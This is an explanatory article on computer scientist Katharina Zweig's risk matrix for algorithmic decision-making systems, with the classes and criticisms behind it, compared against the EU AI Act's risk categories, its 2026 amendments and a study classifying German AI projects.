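# Katharina Zweig on the EU AI Act and Risk-Based Regulation

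## Katharina Zweig's role in the German debate and the rules of the AI Act

Katharina Zweig is a German computer scientist who studies software that makes decisions about people. She is a professor in Kaiserslautern, where she leads the Algorithm Accountability Lab, and has advised the German parliament on how the state should control such software. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to August 2028. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Zweig had argued for a similar principle before the proposal, notably in a risk matrix she and her doctoral student Tobias Krafft published in January 2019.

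### Zweig's public work

Zweig studied biochemistry and bioinformatics in Tübingen and then worked on the analysis of complex networks. It bothered her that researchers had about 60 ways to rank the nodes of a network by importance but little guidance on which to use. She took her answer from the network researcher Steve Borgatti. News and influenza travel through a network differently, so the right measure depends on the social process, and no one can interpret the number without knowing that process. Zweig says on her university page that her group extended this question from networks to data science in general, and that she renamed it the Algorithm Accountability Lab in 2017 to reflect the change.

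In September 2018, Zweig joined the Bundestag's inquiry commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) on artificial intelligence, a panel of 19 members of the German federal parliament and 19 outside experts. According to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018), the commission was to recommend how society could use the opportunities of AI and limit its risks. Her term ended in 2020, before the AI Act was drafted.

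Zweig came to the commission with data on Google's search engine, which her lab had tested before the 2017 federal election with AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog organisation she co-founded. "Filter bubbles", in which personalised results show voters only news that fits their existing politics, were much discussed at the time but had hardly been measured. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that ran the same searches at fixed times and sent in the results. People downloaded it 4,384 times, and it gathered almost six million result lists. In *Black Box Analysen zur Kontrolle von ADM-Systemen*, a handout for the commission, she reported that the results of two users who searched for the same politician differed on average by only one or two links. For political parties the difference was three or four links, many of them pages of local party branches.

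General readers are more likely to know her books. *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no tact") came out in 2019, the year she won the Communicator Prize for science communication. *Die KI war's!* ("The AI did it!", 2023) is about the pitfalls of AI, and *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does the AI know that it knows nothing?", 2025) is about chatbots and AI agents. She also has a business interest in the field. In 2019 she, her husband and Krafft founded Trusted AI GmbH, which advises organisations on buying and introducing AI.

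### Poetry and judgment

At the commission's first session, on 27 September 2018, the president of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble, spoke of an AI that would write poetry and would reward and punish. Zweig put his words on a slide the next day. In the talk *Wer soll richten* (2018), Zweig reduced them to two fears that differ in German by a single letter, *sie wird dichten* (it will write poetry) and *sie wird richten* (it will pass judgment). In an undated leaflet from the Algorithm Accountability Lab, whose reading list suggests it dates from 2018, poetry stands for the fear that AI will replace people even in the most human activities, and judgment for the fear that it will make decisions about people.

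She continued to pair the two fears in her 2019 talks, including *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung* in May and *KI als Dichter und Richter?* ("AI as poet and judge?") in July. The July title gives the two fears equal weight, but almost all of the slides are about the judge.

Zweig uses the term algorithmic decision-making system, or ADM system, for software that scores or classifies people or cases and so makes, prepares or replaces a decision. Her standard examples include credit scoring by Schufa, the German credit bureau, and the risk classes of car insurers. She studies the code together with the training data, the staff who use the output, the people the system rates and the exact social question it is supposed to answer.

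To show why such systems go wrong, Zweig had her audience classify people themselves. The leaflet contains a chart of convicted criminals and innocent citizens, plotted by the blood levels of two invented hormones. The audience has to draw a straight line that separates the groups as well as possible, which is roughly what a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, does. They then place a new person, Frau Müller, on one side of the line. Any line leaves at least four people on the wrong side, and at least three different lines reach that minimum.

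That is the result if all errors count the same, and people disagree about whether they do. The jurist William Blackstone would rather let ten guilty people go than see one innocent person in prison. Zweig gives the former US vice president Dick Cheney as the opposite case. The two preferences produce very different lines from the same data and algorithm. Someone has to decide how much each kind of error counts before the machine can learn anything, and Zweig told her audience in May 2019 that this is a decision for society. The July version uses employees instead of criminals. An employer who most wants to avoid a bad hire needs a different line from one who most wants to avoid missing a good one, and Zweig used this to argue that works councils must have a say.

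Zweig also argues that withholding a protected attribute does not by itself prevent discrimination. If men and women in the data follow different patterns, a decision rule that ignores sex can treat one group worse. She also points out that rejected applicants can never prove the prediction wrong, because they never get the job. Small error rates are also misleading when a system is looking for something rare. Her example is an American system for identifying terrorists, advertised with a false positive rate of 0.008 percent. In a population of 55 million, that means flagging 4,400 innocent people to find a few hundred suspects, so she estimated that probably under 20 percent of the alarms were correct.

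The evidence closest to her own research concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (2019), Zweig reports what she and Krafft found about the people in its highest risk category. Somewhat more than 70 percent reoffended when the prediction concerned crime in general, but only about 25 percent did when it concerned violent crime. Her slides from the same year give 20 percent for serious offences, and those from July give only 50 percent for ordinary ones, so the figures are approximate.

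A low hit rate does not show that a human judge would do better. Zweig concedes that there are real reasons for the demand for machine judgment, including that Black Americans are about six times as likely to be imprisoned as white Americans. Accordingly, in her July slides she recommends checking the human, the machine and the two together for bias. In the book she makes a more damaging point about COMPAS, writing that guessing from general reoffending rates would have been only a little worse, and everyone would have known that it was guessing.

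She therefore wanted to limit technical regulation to as few ADM systems as possible, so that the rules would not hold back innovation. The handout summarising what she had told the commission on 14 October 2018 restricts such regulation to systems that judge people or objects close to people, especially if they contain a learning component. She thought decisions about objects, for instance in a production process, generally needed no technical control. The handout still calls for continuous analysis of Google's search engine, even though it ranks web pages rather than people, because personalised results make it harder for society to check who receives which information.

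### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act covers more than ADM systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Zweig's examples of the poet and the judge both fit that definition. In 2018 Zweig joined Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network. Its explainer *AI Act der Europäischen Union* distinguishes four levels of risk.

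The first consists of prohibited practices, including manipulative and exploitative systems, and social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour with data taken out of its original context. Police may not identify people in public by their biometric features in real time, except for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only with prior approval from a court or an authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans can also apply to an ordinary image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards.

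High-risk systems are legal but carry the bulk of the Act's duties. A system can enter this category in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that already falls under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, as medical devices do. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include:

- biometrics and critical infrastructure
- education, for example the grading of exams
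- hiring and the management of workers
- essential services, for example credit scoring
- policing, migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

An AI system is presumed to be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Under certain conditions, the provider can rebut this presumption by concluding that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

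Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and use training data that is representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make effective human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before it is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. Outside bodies test mainly biometric systems and products that already need such a test under other EU law.

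The third level carries only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. All other AI systems count as minimal risk. This level includes most AI systems, such as those in video games, and their providers have no duties beyond any voluntary code they sign.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit a scheme based on uses, because the same model can end up in a video game or a hiring tool. The Act therefore has separate rules for them. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model and show that they respect European copyright law. The Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total training computation, as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning harm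 that could spread through the many products built on them. Providers of these models have stricter duties, including on cybersecurity.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or authority that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers, who use a system in their work, also have duties. A public office that answers citizens' questions with a chatbot is a deployer. Importers and distributors must comply too. The law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Military and national security uses are exempt, as are systems built solely for research and people who use AI privately. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower figure.

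### From the 2021 proposal to December 2026

In October 2020 the EU's heads of government asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. The Commission presented its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023, the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules, including those for Annex III systems, were due to apply two years later.

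The high-risk rules did not take effect on that date. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final version on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them were not ready in time.

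The dates below follow the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for these, the bans, AI literacy and general-purpose models |
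| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In early December 2026, everything in the first four rows applies. The change that ordinary users were most likely to notice came in August, when companies had to start labelling AI-generated content and telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or an automated hotline, as Bergt (2026) explained in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*.

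The Act's duties take effect in an odd order given Zweig's contrast, though this is an inference from her 2019 talks, which predate the Act. The duties for chatbots, image generators and the models behind them, the poets in her contrast, already apply. The software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, which she had put at the centre of the problem, faces no high-risk duties under the Act for another year, although the outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, already apply to it.

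Some of that software will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the amendment clarifies that this exception also covers later copies of the same unchanged model. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030.

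## The 2019 risk matrix: harm, dependence and five classes of regulation

The risk matrix comes from Krafft and Zweig's 2019 study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*. They wanted a way to decide how closely society should check an ADM system. Checking all systems equally would tie up resources in government and companies. Software that might suggest the wrong dress to a shopper does not need the same scrutiny as software that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease.

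They rate the use of a system rather than its code. The same kind of recommender system can choose clothing ads, news stories or search results, and a mistake matters much more in some uses than in others. They therefore reject an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a general inspection of algorithms named after the German bodies that test cars. In their view, nobody can approve an ADM system without knowing the social setting it will work in.

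Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab had already sketched the idea as coloured zones in its handout for the Bundestag's inquiry commission. Experts check the design of systems in the yellow zone, only comprehensible systems are allowed in the orange zone, and red marks the limit for ADM systems. The vzbv study turned these zones into numbered classes with specific duties.

### The two axes

The horizontal axis shows potential harm, increasing to the right. Krafft and Zweig add together the harm that wrong decisions do to individuals and any further harm to society as a whole. They call this further harm "superlinear", which suggests that it can grow faster than the number of people affected.

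Airline seating shows how the extra harm can arise. In a passenger survey, 35 percent of Ryanair customers who were unwilling to pay extra sat apart from their group, compared with an overall average of 18 percent. Most of them were only annoyed. But the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the escape routes, and can slow it down considerably. This harm arises from how people react to one another, so adding up individual passengers' annoyance would not reveal it.

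In other cases, the extra harm is to something everyone shares. Skipping a false news story takes a user only a few seconds, but masses of such stories can undermine trust in a government or in democracy. Credit scoring can seriously harm both individuals and society. A wrong score can stop a reliable borrower from building a house. If scores are generally too generous, banks eventually stop lending, and if they are too harsh, the economy loses opportunities.

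Potential harm also depends on the audience. YouTube's autoplay function, which picks the next video, uses the same software and data for adults and toddlers. Krafft and Zweig see far more potential harm when toddlers are watching because, unlike adults, they cannot stop a disturbing video. Technical settings can also move a system along the axis. Google's search engine would shift to the right if it personalised its results more strongly, because filter bubbles would become more likely.

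The vertical axis of the 2019 matrix is the possibility of re-evaluation, meaning how easily someone the system has misjudged can get a second assessment. A later version, published by Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), replaces this with "dependence on the decision", which is high where re-evaluation is difficult.

Competition lowers dependence if the competitors use different ADM systems. A customer who gets odd recommendations from one online shop can try another. Monopolies raise dependence, but a right of appeal can offset this. In some German states, computers already check income tax returns. Taxpayers cannot take their return to another tax office, but they can object, and a human official then reviews the case.

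Risk is lowest in the top left corner of the matrix, where Krafft and Zweig put product recommendations. It is highest in the bottom right, where they put the "Citizen Score" that they expected China to introduce from 2020. This state rating of each citizen's conduct would draw on data such as debts, social contacts and movements, and they feared that it would make a new form of totalitarianism possible. Even a perfectly accurate score could do this, so the harm axis covers more than harm from wrong decisions, although they define it that way.

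### The five classes and their duties

The matrix has five classes, numbered 0 to 4. The duties are cumulative, so a system in class 3 must also meet the requirements of classes 1 and 2. Krafft and Zweig distinguish transparency, which means providing information, from traceability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*), which means giving inspectors enough access to verify that information. People who know the exact rules of a score may manipulate it, so transparency does not have to mean publication, and someone has to decide in each case who receives the information.

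Class 0 has no standing duties. The example is personalised advertising for clothes, where customers soon notice bad suggestions and can go elsewhere. The German Informatics Society had wanted operators to register every ADM system, but Krafft and Zweig saw no general need for this in class 0. Inspectors step in only if someone suspects a problem, for instance that the system shows one group more expensive products than another. They would then compare average prices for the two groups and check whether chance could explain the difference. If they find harm, the system may move up a class.

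In class 1, operators must disclose three things:

- the quality measure, meaning the statistic by which they judge the system's decisions, and how well the system performs on it
- the learning method, such as logistic regression or a neural network
- the system's place in the decision process, including whether a human makes the final decision

They must also provide an interface for black-box audits, in which inspectors vary the inputs and study the outputs without seeing the code. As a rule of thumb, any ADM system used in a decision process subject to legal requirements belongs in at least this class.

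Krafft and Zweig use Google's search engine as their example for class 1 and check how far the company already complied. Google had published more than 150 pages on how its human raters judge search results, which was more than class 1 requires, but it kept the results of those ratings secret. It had revealed almost nothing about its learning method.

Class 2 covers systems that can do serious harm and leave people with limited chances of a second assessment. Operators must also state which characteristics the system uses and where the data come from. Inspectors can then look for legally questionable variables such as age or sex, and for obvious stand-ins, such as a history of drugstore purchases, which can easily reveal a customer's sex. Operators must hand over the system's results in a form that lets inspectors recalculate its quality. The main example is the job platform Stepstone, whose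 personalised job ads could discriminate by showing some vacancies only to young people. Krafft and Zweig knew of no publication in which Stepstone disclosed its data or its quality measure.

They also put Facebook's news feed in class 2, but for a different reason. Technical and data protection obstacles made it nearly impossible to repeat the lab's Google study on Facebook, and Krafft and Zweig assume the worst case where information is missing. This gives companies a reason to open their systems to outside testing, since good evidence can keep a system in a lower class.

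Class 3 goes much further. Inspectors receive the training data itself, along with either the settings they need to repeat the training or a certified copy of the program code. The operator may use only explainable methods of machine learning. In 2019 that meant simple methods, such as linear regression or a single decision tree. It ruled out neural networks, although researchers were working on ways to explain them. The lab's handout had called a similar limit a very strong restriction.

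The example for class 3 is software that decides which voters see which election ads. German broadcasting law guarantees parties equal access to airtime, and such a system could favour some of them, deliberately or by accident. Krafft and Zweig were also willing to consider compulsory registration for systems in class 3 and above.

They warn that releasing code can achieve little by itself. In 2017 France published its tax software, which had 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions and was written in an in-house language called "m". It did not release the compiler needed to run the program, so researchers could not test it until hackathon participants built one.

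In class 4, operators should not use learning ADM systems. The overview of the classes allows an exception if the operator can prove a sufficiently large overall benefit, but the more detailed section on class 4 does not mention this exception or give an example of a class 4 system. The clearest candidate is the Citizen Score. Krafft and Zweig also suggest that it might be better not to use learning systems to advertise medical services, because the systems could recommend untested treatments to vulnerable people. The ban covers only systems that learn from data, so, read literally, it would not apply to a score calculated from a fixed table of points.

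Although the study was about consumers, its authors wanted the classes to apply to employees, students and defendants too. They called for one general law instead of parallel rules in consumer, labour and tax law. *Algorithmenkontrolle*, vzbv's position paper of May 2019, also placed a "risk check" before its list of regulatory instruments.

### A worked example: scoring drivers

In telematics car insurance, an ADM system monitors how customers drive and sets their premiums accordingly. Krafft and Zweig point out that a driver with an unfairly bad score pays too much, and that the seriousness of this harm depends on the driver's income. They saw no wider harm to society at the time. Dependence was low because telematics was voluntary and enough insurers still offered ordinary tariffs.

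They say that checks after a suspicion are not enough, and that insurers should set up a permanent interface to test for discrimination. Providing such an interface is the central duty of class 1, though they do not give the system a class number.

Suppose the software, data and error rate stay the same and only the market changes. The last three placements in the table are illustrations and do not come from Krafft and Zweig.

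| Market | How a misjudged driver can get a second assessment | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics is voluntary | Choose an ordinary tariff or another insurer | 1 (inferred from the duties they demand) |
| All insurers require telematics, each with its own score | Apply to another insurer | 1, closer to class 2 (illustration) |
| All insurers buy the same score from one company | Appeal to a human | 2 (illustration) |
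| All insurers buy the same score and none allows appeals | No way | 3 (illustration) |

The third row may still have dozens of insurers, but they no longer offer a second opinion. The scoring company would have to say which data it uses and let inspectors recalculate its quality figures. In the fourth row, it would also have to hand over the training data and replace any neural network with a simpler model, even though its software is no worse than before. A right of appeal would bring the system back to class 2.

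Krafft and Zweig go further in a footnote, writing that if telematics changed its place in the insurance market, a new assessment might even lead to a call for a ban. But they attribute this to a drastic change in potential harm, which is the other axis. This makes sense because an unfair premium does more damage to someone who cannot avoid it. It also means that the axes are not independent. A lack of alternatives can push a system down and to the right at the same time, and they do not explain how to avoid counting it twice.

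### Accountability from the affected person's side

*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, an article by Krafft, Zweig and the social scientist Pascal König, brought the matrix to an international audience. It appeared online in October 2020 and in print in *Regulation & Governance* in 2022. The article gives the matrix a theoretical basis, the principal-agent model, in which a principal relies on an agent who may have different interests and usually knows more. A typical example is a company that hires a manager.

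The article applies this to ADM systems by treating the person whom the system assesses as the principal, although the bank or employer that uses the software would be the more obvious choice. The agent is the ADM system together with the people who commission, design and operate it. A job applicant did not choose the employer's screening software and has no right to a positive decision, but can legitimately expect the software not to discriminate. The article calls the gap between such expectations and what the system does "agency loss".

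Agency loss is possible because people may not know what a system aims for or how good it is, what information it uses, or what it does in the background. Krafft and colleagues match each class to a form of accountability that institutions can enforce, because most people lack the time and expertise to solve these problems themselves and companies may have good reasons to keep some details secret.

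| Class | Form of accountability | Example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market: unhappy customers switch | Clothes that a company selects for customers, who return what they dislike |
| 1 | Outcome: inspectors test overall results | Search ads that may favour the search company's own products |
| 2 | Objectives: inspectors verify what the system optimises | Software that selects job applicants; social network feeds |
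| 3 | Process: inspectors trace how developers built the system and how it decides | Breast cancer detection from medical scans |
| 4 | No use | Lethal autonomous weapons, as a controversial case |

The step from outcomes to objectives is the most original part. Inspectors can verify whether suitably designed software meets a particular fairness condition without understanding everything else about it. They can't check a human recruiter's mind for prejudice, so in this respect software can be easier to hold to account than a person.

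No audit can determine which condition is right, though. According to the article, someone still has to make the choice Blackstone and Cheney disagreed about when programs are used to predict reoffending.

The article also broadens the second axis into the "scope for agency loss". The axis still covers how easily people can switch to another system, and state-run systems rank high because people often cannot opt out. It now also covers whether people can judge the results themselves, whether the system is complex enough to learn something unexpected, and whether it acts without a human. A company could therefore raise its system's risk by removing the human reviewer, even if its customers had as many alternatives as before.

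Krafft and colleagues assign regulatory instruments to five overall levels of risk, but they do not cover every combination of harm and scope for agency loss. For the remaining combinations, they offer a general rule that if either factor rises or falls while the other stays the same, the intensity of regulation should rise or fall with it.

### Problems with placing a system

A system's position in the matrix depends on who places it there. Krafft and Zweig concede that the Chinese government would put the Citizen Score much further to the left, because it would see large benefits for society. They propose a workshop in which all the important parties, such as consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and lawyers, should largely agree by the end. They do not say what happens if the group remains divided, which is a serious gap because a company whose product is close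 to a boundary has an interest in the lower class. For class 4 they want new democratic procedures, but they leave open who would decide and what training those people would need.

Apart from the rule of thumb for class 1, no test separates one class from the next. Class 3, for example, begins where the risk exceeds a level "set by society". Krafft and Zweig defend the number of classes by saying that it remained stable in their discussions with experts, and they recommended further workshops to see whether it would hold. In the later article, Krafft and colleagues argue that hard thresholds would not be useful, because tolerance of risk depends on social values and regulators still have to examine each case in detail. This leaves room for political advertising to fall into more than one class. Software that distributes election ads was the model case for class 3 in 2019, but the later article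 mentions political microtargeting under class 4, as a practice that some people want to ban.

One system can also appear in several places in the matrix. This is intentional where the same software has different uses or audiences, as with YouTube. It is more awkward when a single product can do several kinds of harm. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 only for filter bubbles, and only while personalisation remains low. They give no rule for combining this with a different rating for, say, health information. A tool from IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, addresses this problem by placing each capability of a system separately in a matrix of potential damage and dependence. The centre planned to publish the tool in 2026.

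The broadest criticism comes from the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, responds to the Commission's 2021 draft and discusses Krafft and Zweig's scheme as one of the draft's forerunners. The three consider such ratings promising, but object that the ratings simplify heavily and that the harms of AI are hard to foresee, let alone quantify. They think fixed levels are feasible only to a very limited extent for now.

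They also split the second axis into seven factors. One is whether people can make a decision in practice as well as in theory, which usefully corrects the 2019 version. A customer who does not know that a score exists, or cannot understand it, gains little from having ten other providers to choose from.

Heesen and colleagues would have state bodies or their appointees do the rating where the state plans compulsory rules, and companies or developers do it elsewhere. This is somewhat circular, because the rating is supposed to show whether a system needs rules.

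Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner (2020), in *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, use different axes, comparing the risks of the technology, such as bias and opacity, with the risks of its application. In *Ein KI-TÜV für Europa*, Müller presents this matrix as an alternative to the risk pyramid of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had drawn on Krafft and Zweig's work but ranked systems on a single scale. His complaint about the single scale does not apply to Krafft and Zweig's matrix.

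Müller's treatment of COMPAS points to a weakness in the 2019 matrix. The program uses 137 parameters, and other researchers reduced bias and made the results easier to follow by using fewer. Müller argues that such a change could in theory move COMPAS from the red zone to the yellow one. In the 2019 matrix, simplifying the model would help only if it reduced the potential harm, because defendants would be just as dependent on the court as before. The article with König partly addresses this weakness by counting complexity towards the second axis.

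Krafft and Zweig partly anticipated the objection that harm is hard to foresee. Inspectors can reassess a class 0 system when a problem emerges, and missing information counts against the operator. Krafft and colleagues also argue that uncertainty can justify stricter regulation. But the worst case is a guess about an unfamiliar system, and a cautious group could put almost any new product in a high class, which is the kind of overregulation the authors wanted to avoid.

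## The AI Act's risk categories tested against the matrix and against German AI systems

The AI Act and the risk matrix both rate the use of a system rather than its technology, rule out a few uses and leave most others unregulated. But to rate a use with the matrix, a group of people has to judge how much harm it could do and how far those affected depend on the decision. Under the Act, a company mostly looks up its product's use in a list.

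### A list and two scales

A list is easier to apply, because the maker of a program that filters job applications can find that use in Annex III without studying the labour market. But an entry stays the same when the market changes. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. Software that scores drivers therefore stays outside the high-risk rules even if every insurer buys the same score and customers can no longer avoid it. In the matrix, that loss of alternatives could move the software from class 1 to class 3.

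The table below compares four systems. The classes come from Krafft and Zweig's 2019 study and their later article with König. The last column is an inference from the Act's text.

| System | Class in the matrix | Category under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's news feed | 2 | Not a listed high-risk use |
| Personalised job ads, as on Stepstone | 2 | High-risk (employment, Annex III) |
| Software that detects breast cancer in scans | 3 | High-risk (medical device, Annex I) |
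| A state "Citizen Score" | 4 (clearest candidate) | Prohibited (social scoring) |

Krafft and Zweig would make Facebook and Stepstone disclose the same things. The Act applies all of its high-risk duties to Stepstone's job ads and none of them to Facebook's news feed, though a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes very large platforms assess the risks of their feeds. The Act puts the job ads and the cancer software in the same category. Under the matrix, the cancer software would face stricter rules and could use only explainable methods, whereas the Act does not exclude neural networks from any high-risk use.

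This happens because the matrix has three classes between no standing duties and a ban, while the Act has only one. Transparency duties don't form a separate lower class, because they depend on whether a system chats with people or produces deepfakes, and they can also apply to high-risk systems. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) leave them out and count three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. They also point out that the high-risk requirements scale with a system's purpose and actual risk, so the Act has some gradation within the high-risk category. A use just below the threshold still has no high-risk duties.

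The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the 2019 matrix has no axis for probability. In the matrix, a rare wrong decision therefore counts as much as a frequent one that could do the same harm.

The two schemes treat simple models very differently. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI name linear and logistic regression as examples of systems that are not AI. The guidelines are not binding and state that no exhaustive list is possible. If courts follow them, though, an operator who replaces a neural network with a regression could escape the Act entirely. Under the matrix, the same change would meet only one of the duties of class 3.

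### Dependence in Article 7

Dependence does appear in the Act, in the rules for changing Annex III. Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use if it belongs to one of the eight areas already in the annex and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging this risk. Five of them come close to the second axis of the matrix:

- how far people depend on the outcome, especially where "for practical or legal reasons it is not reasonably possible to opt-out"
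- how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it
- whether those affected are in a weak position towards the organisation that uses the system
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- whether EU law already provides effective redress or protection

The other criteria are the system's purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes, the harm it has already done, the harm it could do and its benefits. The opt-out criterion was already in the 2021 draft. The benefits criterion came later, and Krafft and Zweig consider benefits only in the exception to class 4.

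So the Act does cover dependence, and in more detail than the 2019 matrix. But the criteria have no weights, and the European Commission's *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list, claims some discretion for the Commission in applying them. More importantly, only the Commission applies the criteria, and only when it revises the list, so a company that classifies its own product never has to consider whether customers can opt out.

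The Commission also cannot use Article 7 to add a ninth area, no matter how dependent people in it are. Its first review of the areas themselves is not due until August 2028.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, including Zweig, criticised the 2021 draft of Article 7 for setting a minimum level of risk without defining it, so that readers had to work it out from the examples in Annex III. They also objected that the draft gave the Commission no way to deal with uses that are too risky to ignore but less risky than anything on that list. Classes 1 and 2 of the matrix would be the natural place for such uses, although the paper does not make this connection. The final Article 7 keeps the same threshold.

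### Sorting 760 German AI projects

Most of the paper, however, is about how many German AI systems would fall into each category of the 2021 draft. In February 2020, two of its authors spoke to the Bundestag's inquiry commission about the need to regulate AI systems and met strong objections that any regulation would probably go too far. Neither side had numbers, so the team set out to count the systems.

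The team used a database run by the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, where any company or person could describe an AI project. They received 760 entries in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. They removed 225 entries that were duplicates, described no product or no recognisable AI, covered several systems at once, or were too vague to classify. Some of these were removed only during the later discussions.

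Two computer scientists, Hauer and Krafft, and a legal scholar, Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil, classified the entries independently in batches of 50 and met after each batch to discuss their differences. Zweig was not among them. If a system fitted several categories, the three raters chose the strictest. They could not settle 21 cases, which left 514 for the count.

| Category in the 2021 draft | Systems | Share |
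|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 160 | 31.1% |
| Transparency duties only | 39 | 7.6% |
| Low-risk | 315 | 61.3% |

The abstract puts the regulated share at about 30 percent and describes the rest as low-risk, but that figure matches only the high-risk systems. In the paper's results, systems with transparency duties also count as regulated, which brings the share to 38.7 percent.

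On the high-risk side, eighteen of the 160 systems belong to vehicles, ships or aircraft. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the draft would not apply directly to such products, but lawmakers would have to take its requirements into account in later rules for each sector. Without these systems, the high-risk share falls to 27.6 percent.

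Medical devices account for 98 of the high-risk systems. Only 25 systems, about 5 percent of the sample, are high-risk because of Annex III. Six of those concern critical infrastructure rather than decisions about people, and another six concern hiring and managing workers. The software Zweig focused on in her 2019 talks therefore makes up a very small share of the systems in this sample that the draft would have regulated.

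That does not mean such software is rare in Germany. Hauer and colleagues warn that the sample is not representative, because people chose whether to list their projects. Operators of risky systems may prefer not to attract attention, others may not realise that they use AI, and nobody systematically entered government systems. The team also points out that nobody is likely to advertise a harmful system, which explains why they found no prohibited ones. Their example, lethal autonomous weapons, is a poor one because the draft exempted purely military systems.

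### Disputed cases

All three raters agreed on 311 of the 514 systems (60.5 percent) before any discussion, compared with the 26 percent expected by chance. The team considers this very high, given that nobody wrote the descriptions with the AI Act in mind. It is less reassuring for a small company that has to classify its own product, because three specialists had to discuss about two in five of the systems, and neither their agreement nor their number of "not sure" votes changed much with practice.

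The computer scientists struggled with the draft's many references to other laws, and the lawyer struggled with technical applications that nobody had explained to outsiders. They were all unsure about the same system in only three cases, so a mixed team could usually resolve its members' doubts.

Most of the 21 cases the team could not settle depended on the meaning of two terms. One was "safety component", a part that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The team could not decide whether this includes the AI noise reduction in a hearing aid, or sea-ice maps that help ships navigate but are not part of any ship. In four more cases, which involved software for producing, buying or saving electricity, they could not tell whether an error might threaten the power supply.

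Predictive maintenance was even harder to classify. If a company keeps its ordinary inspections, the software that predicts faults is probably not a safety component. But Hauer and colleagues expect companies to drop those inspections as they come to trust the software, which would then probably become a safety component. The draft did not resolve this problem, which is much the same as the one with the driver score.

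The other difficult term was "interaction". Providers had to tell people that they were interacting with an AI system unless this was obvious. Most software interacts with people in some way, so a literal reading would have covered far more than chatbots. The raters could not agree whether the duty applied to a canteen checkout that recognises meals with a camera or a banking tool that forecasts a firm's cash flow.

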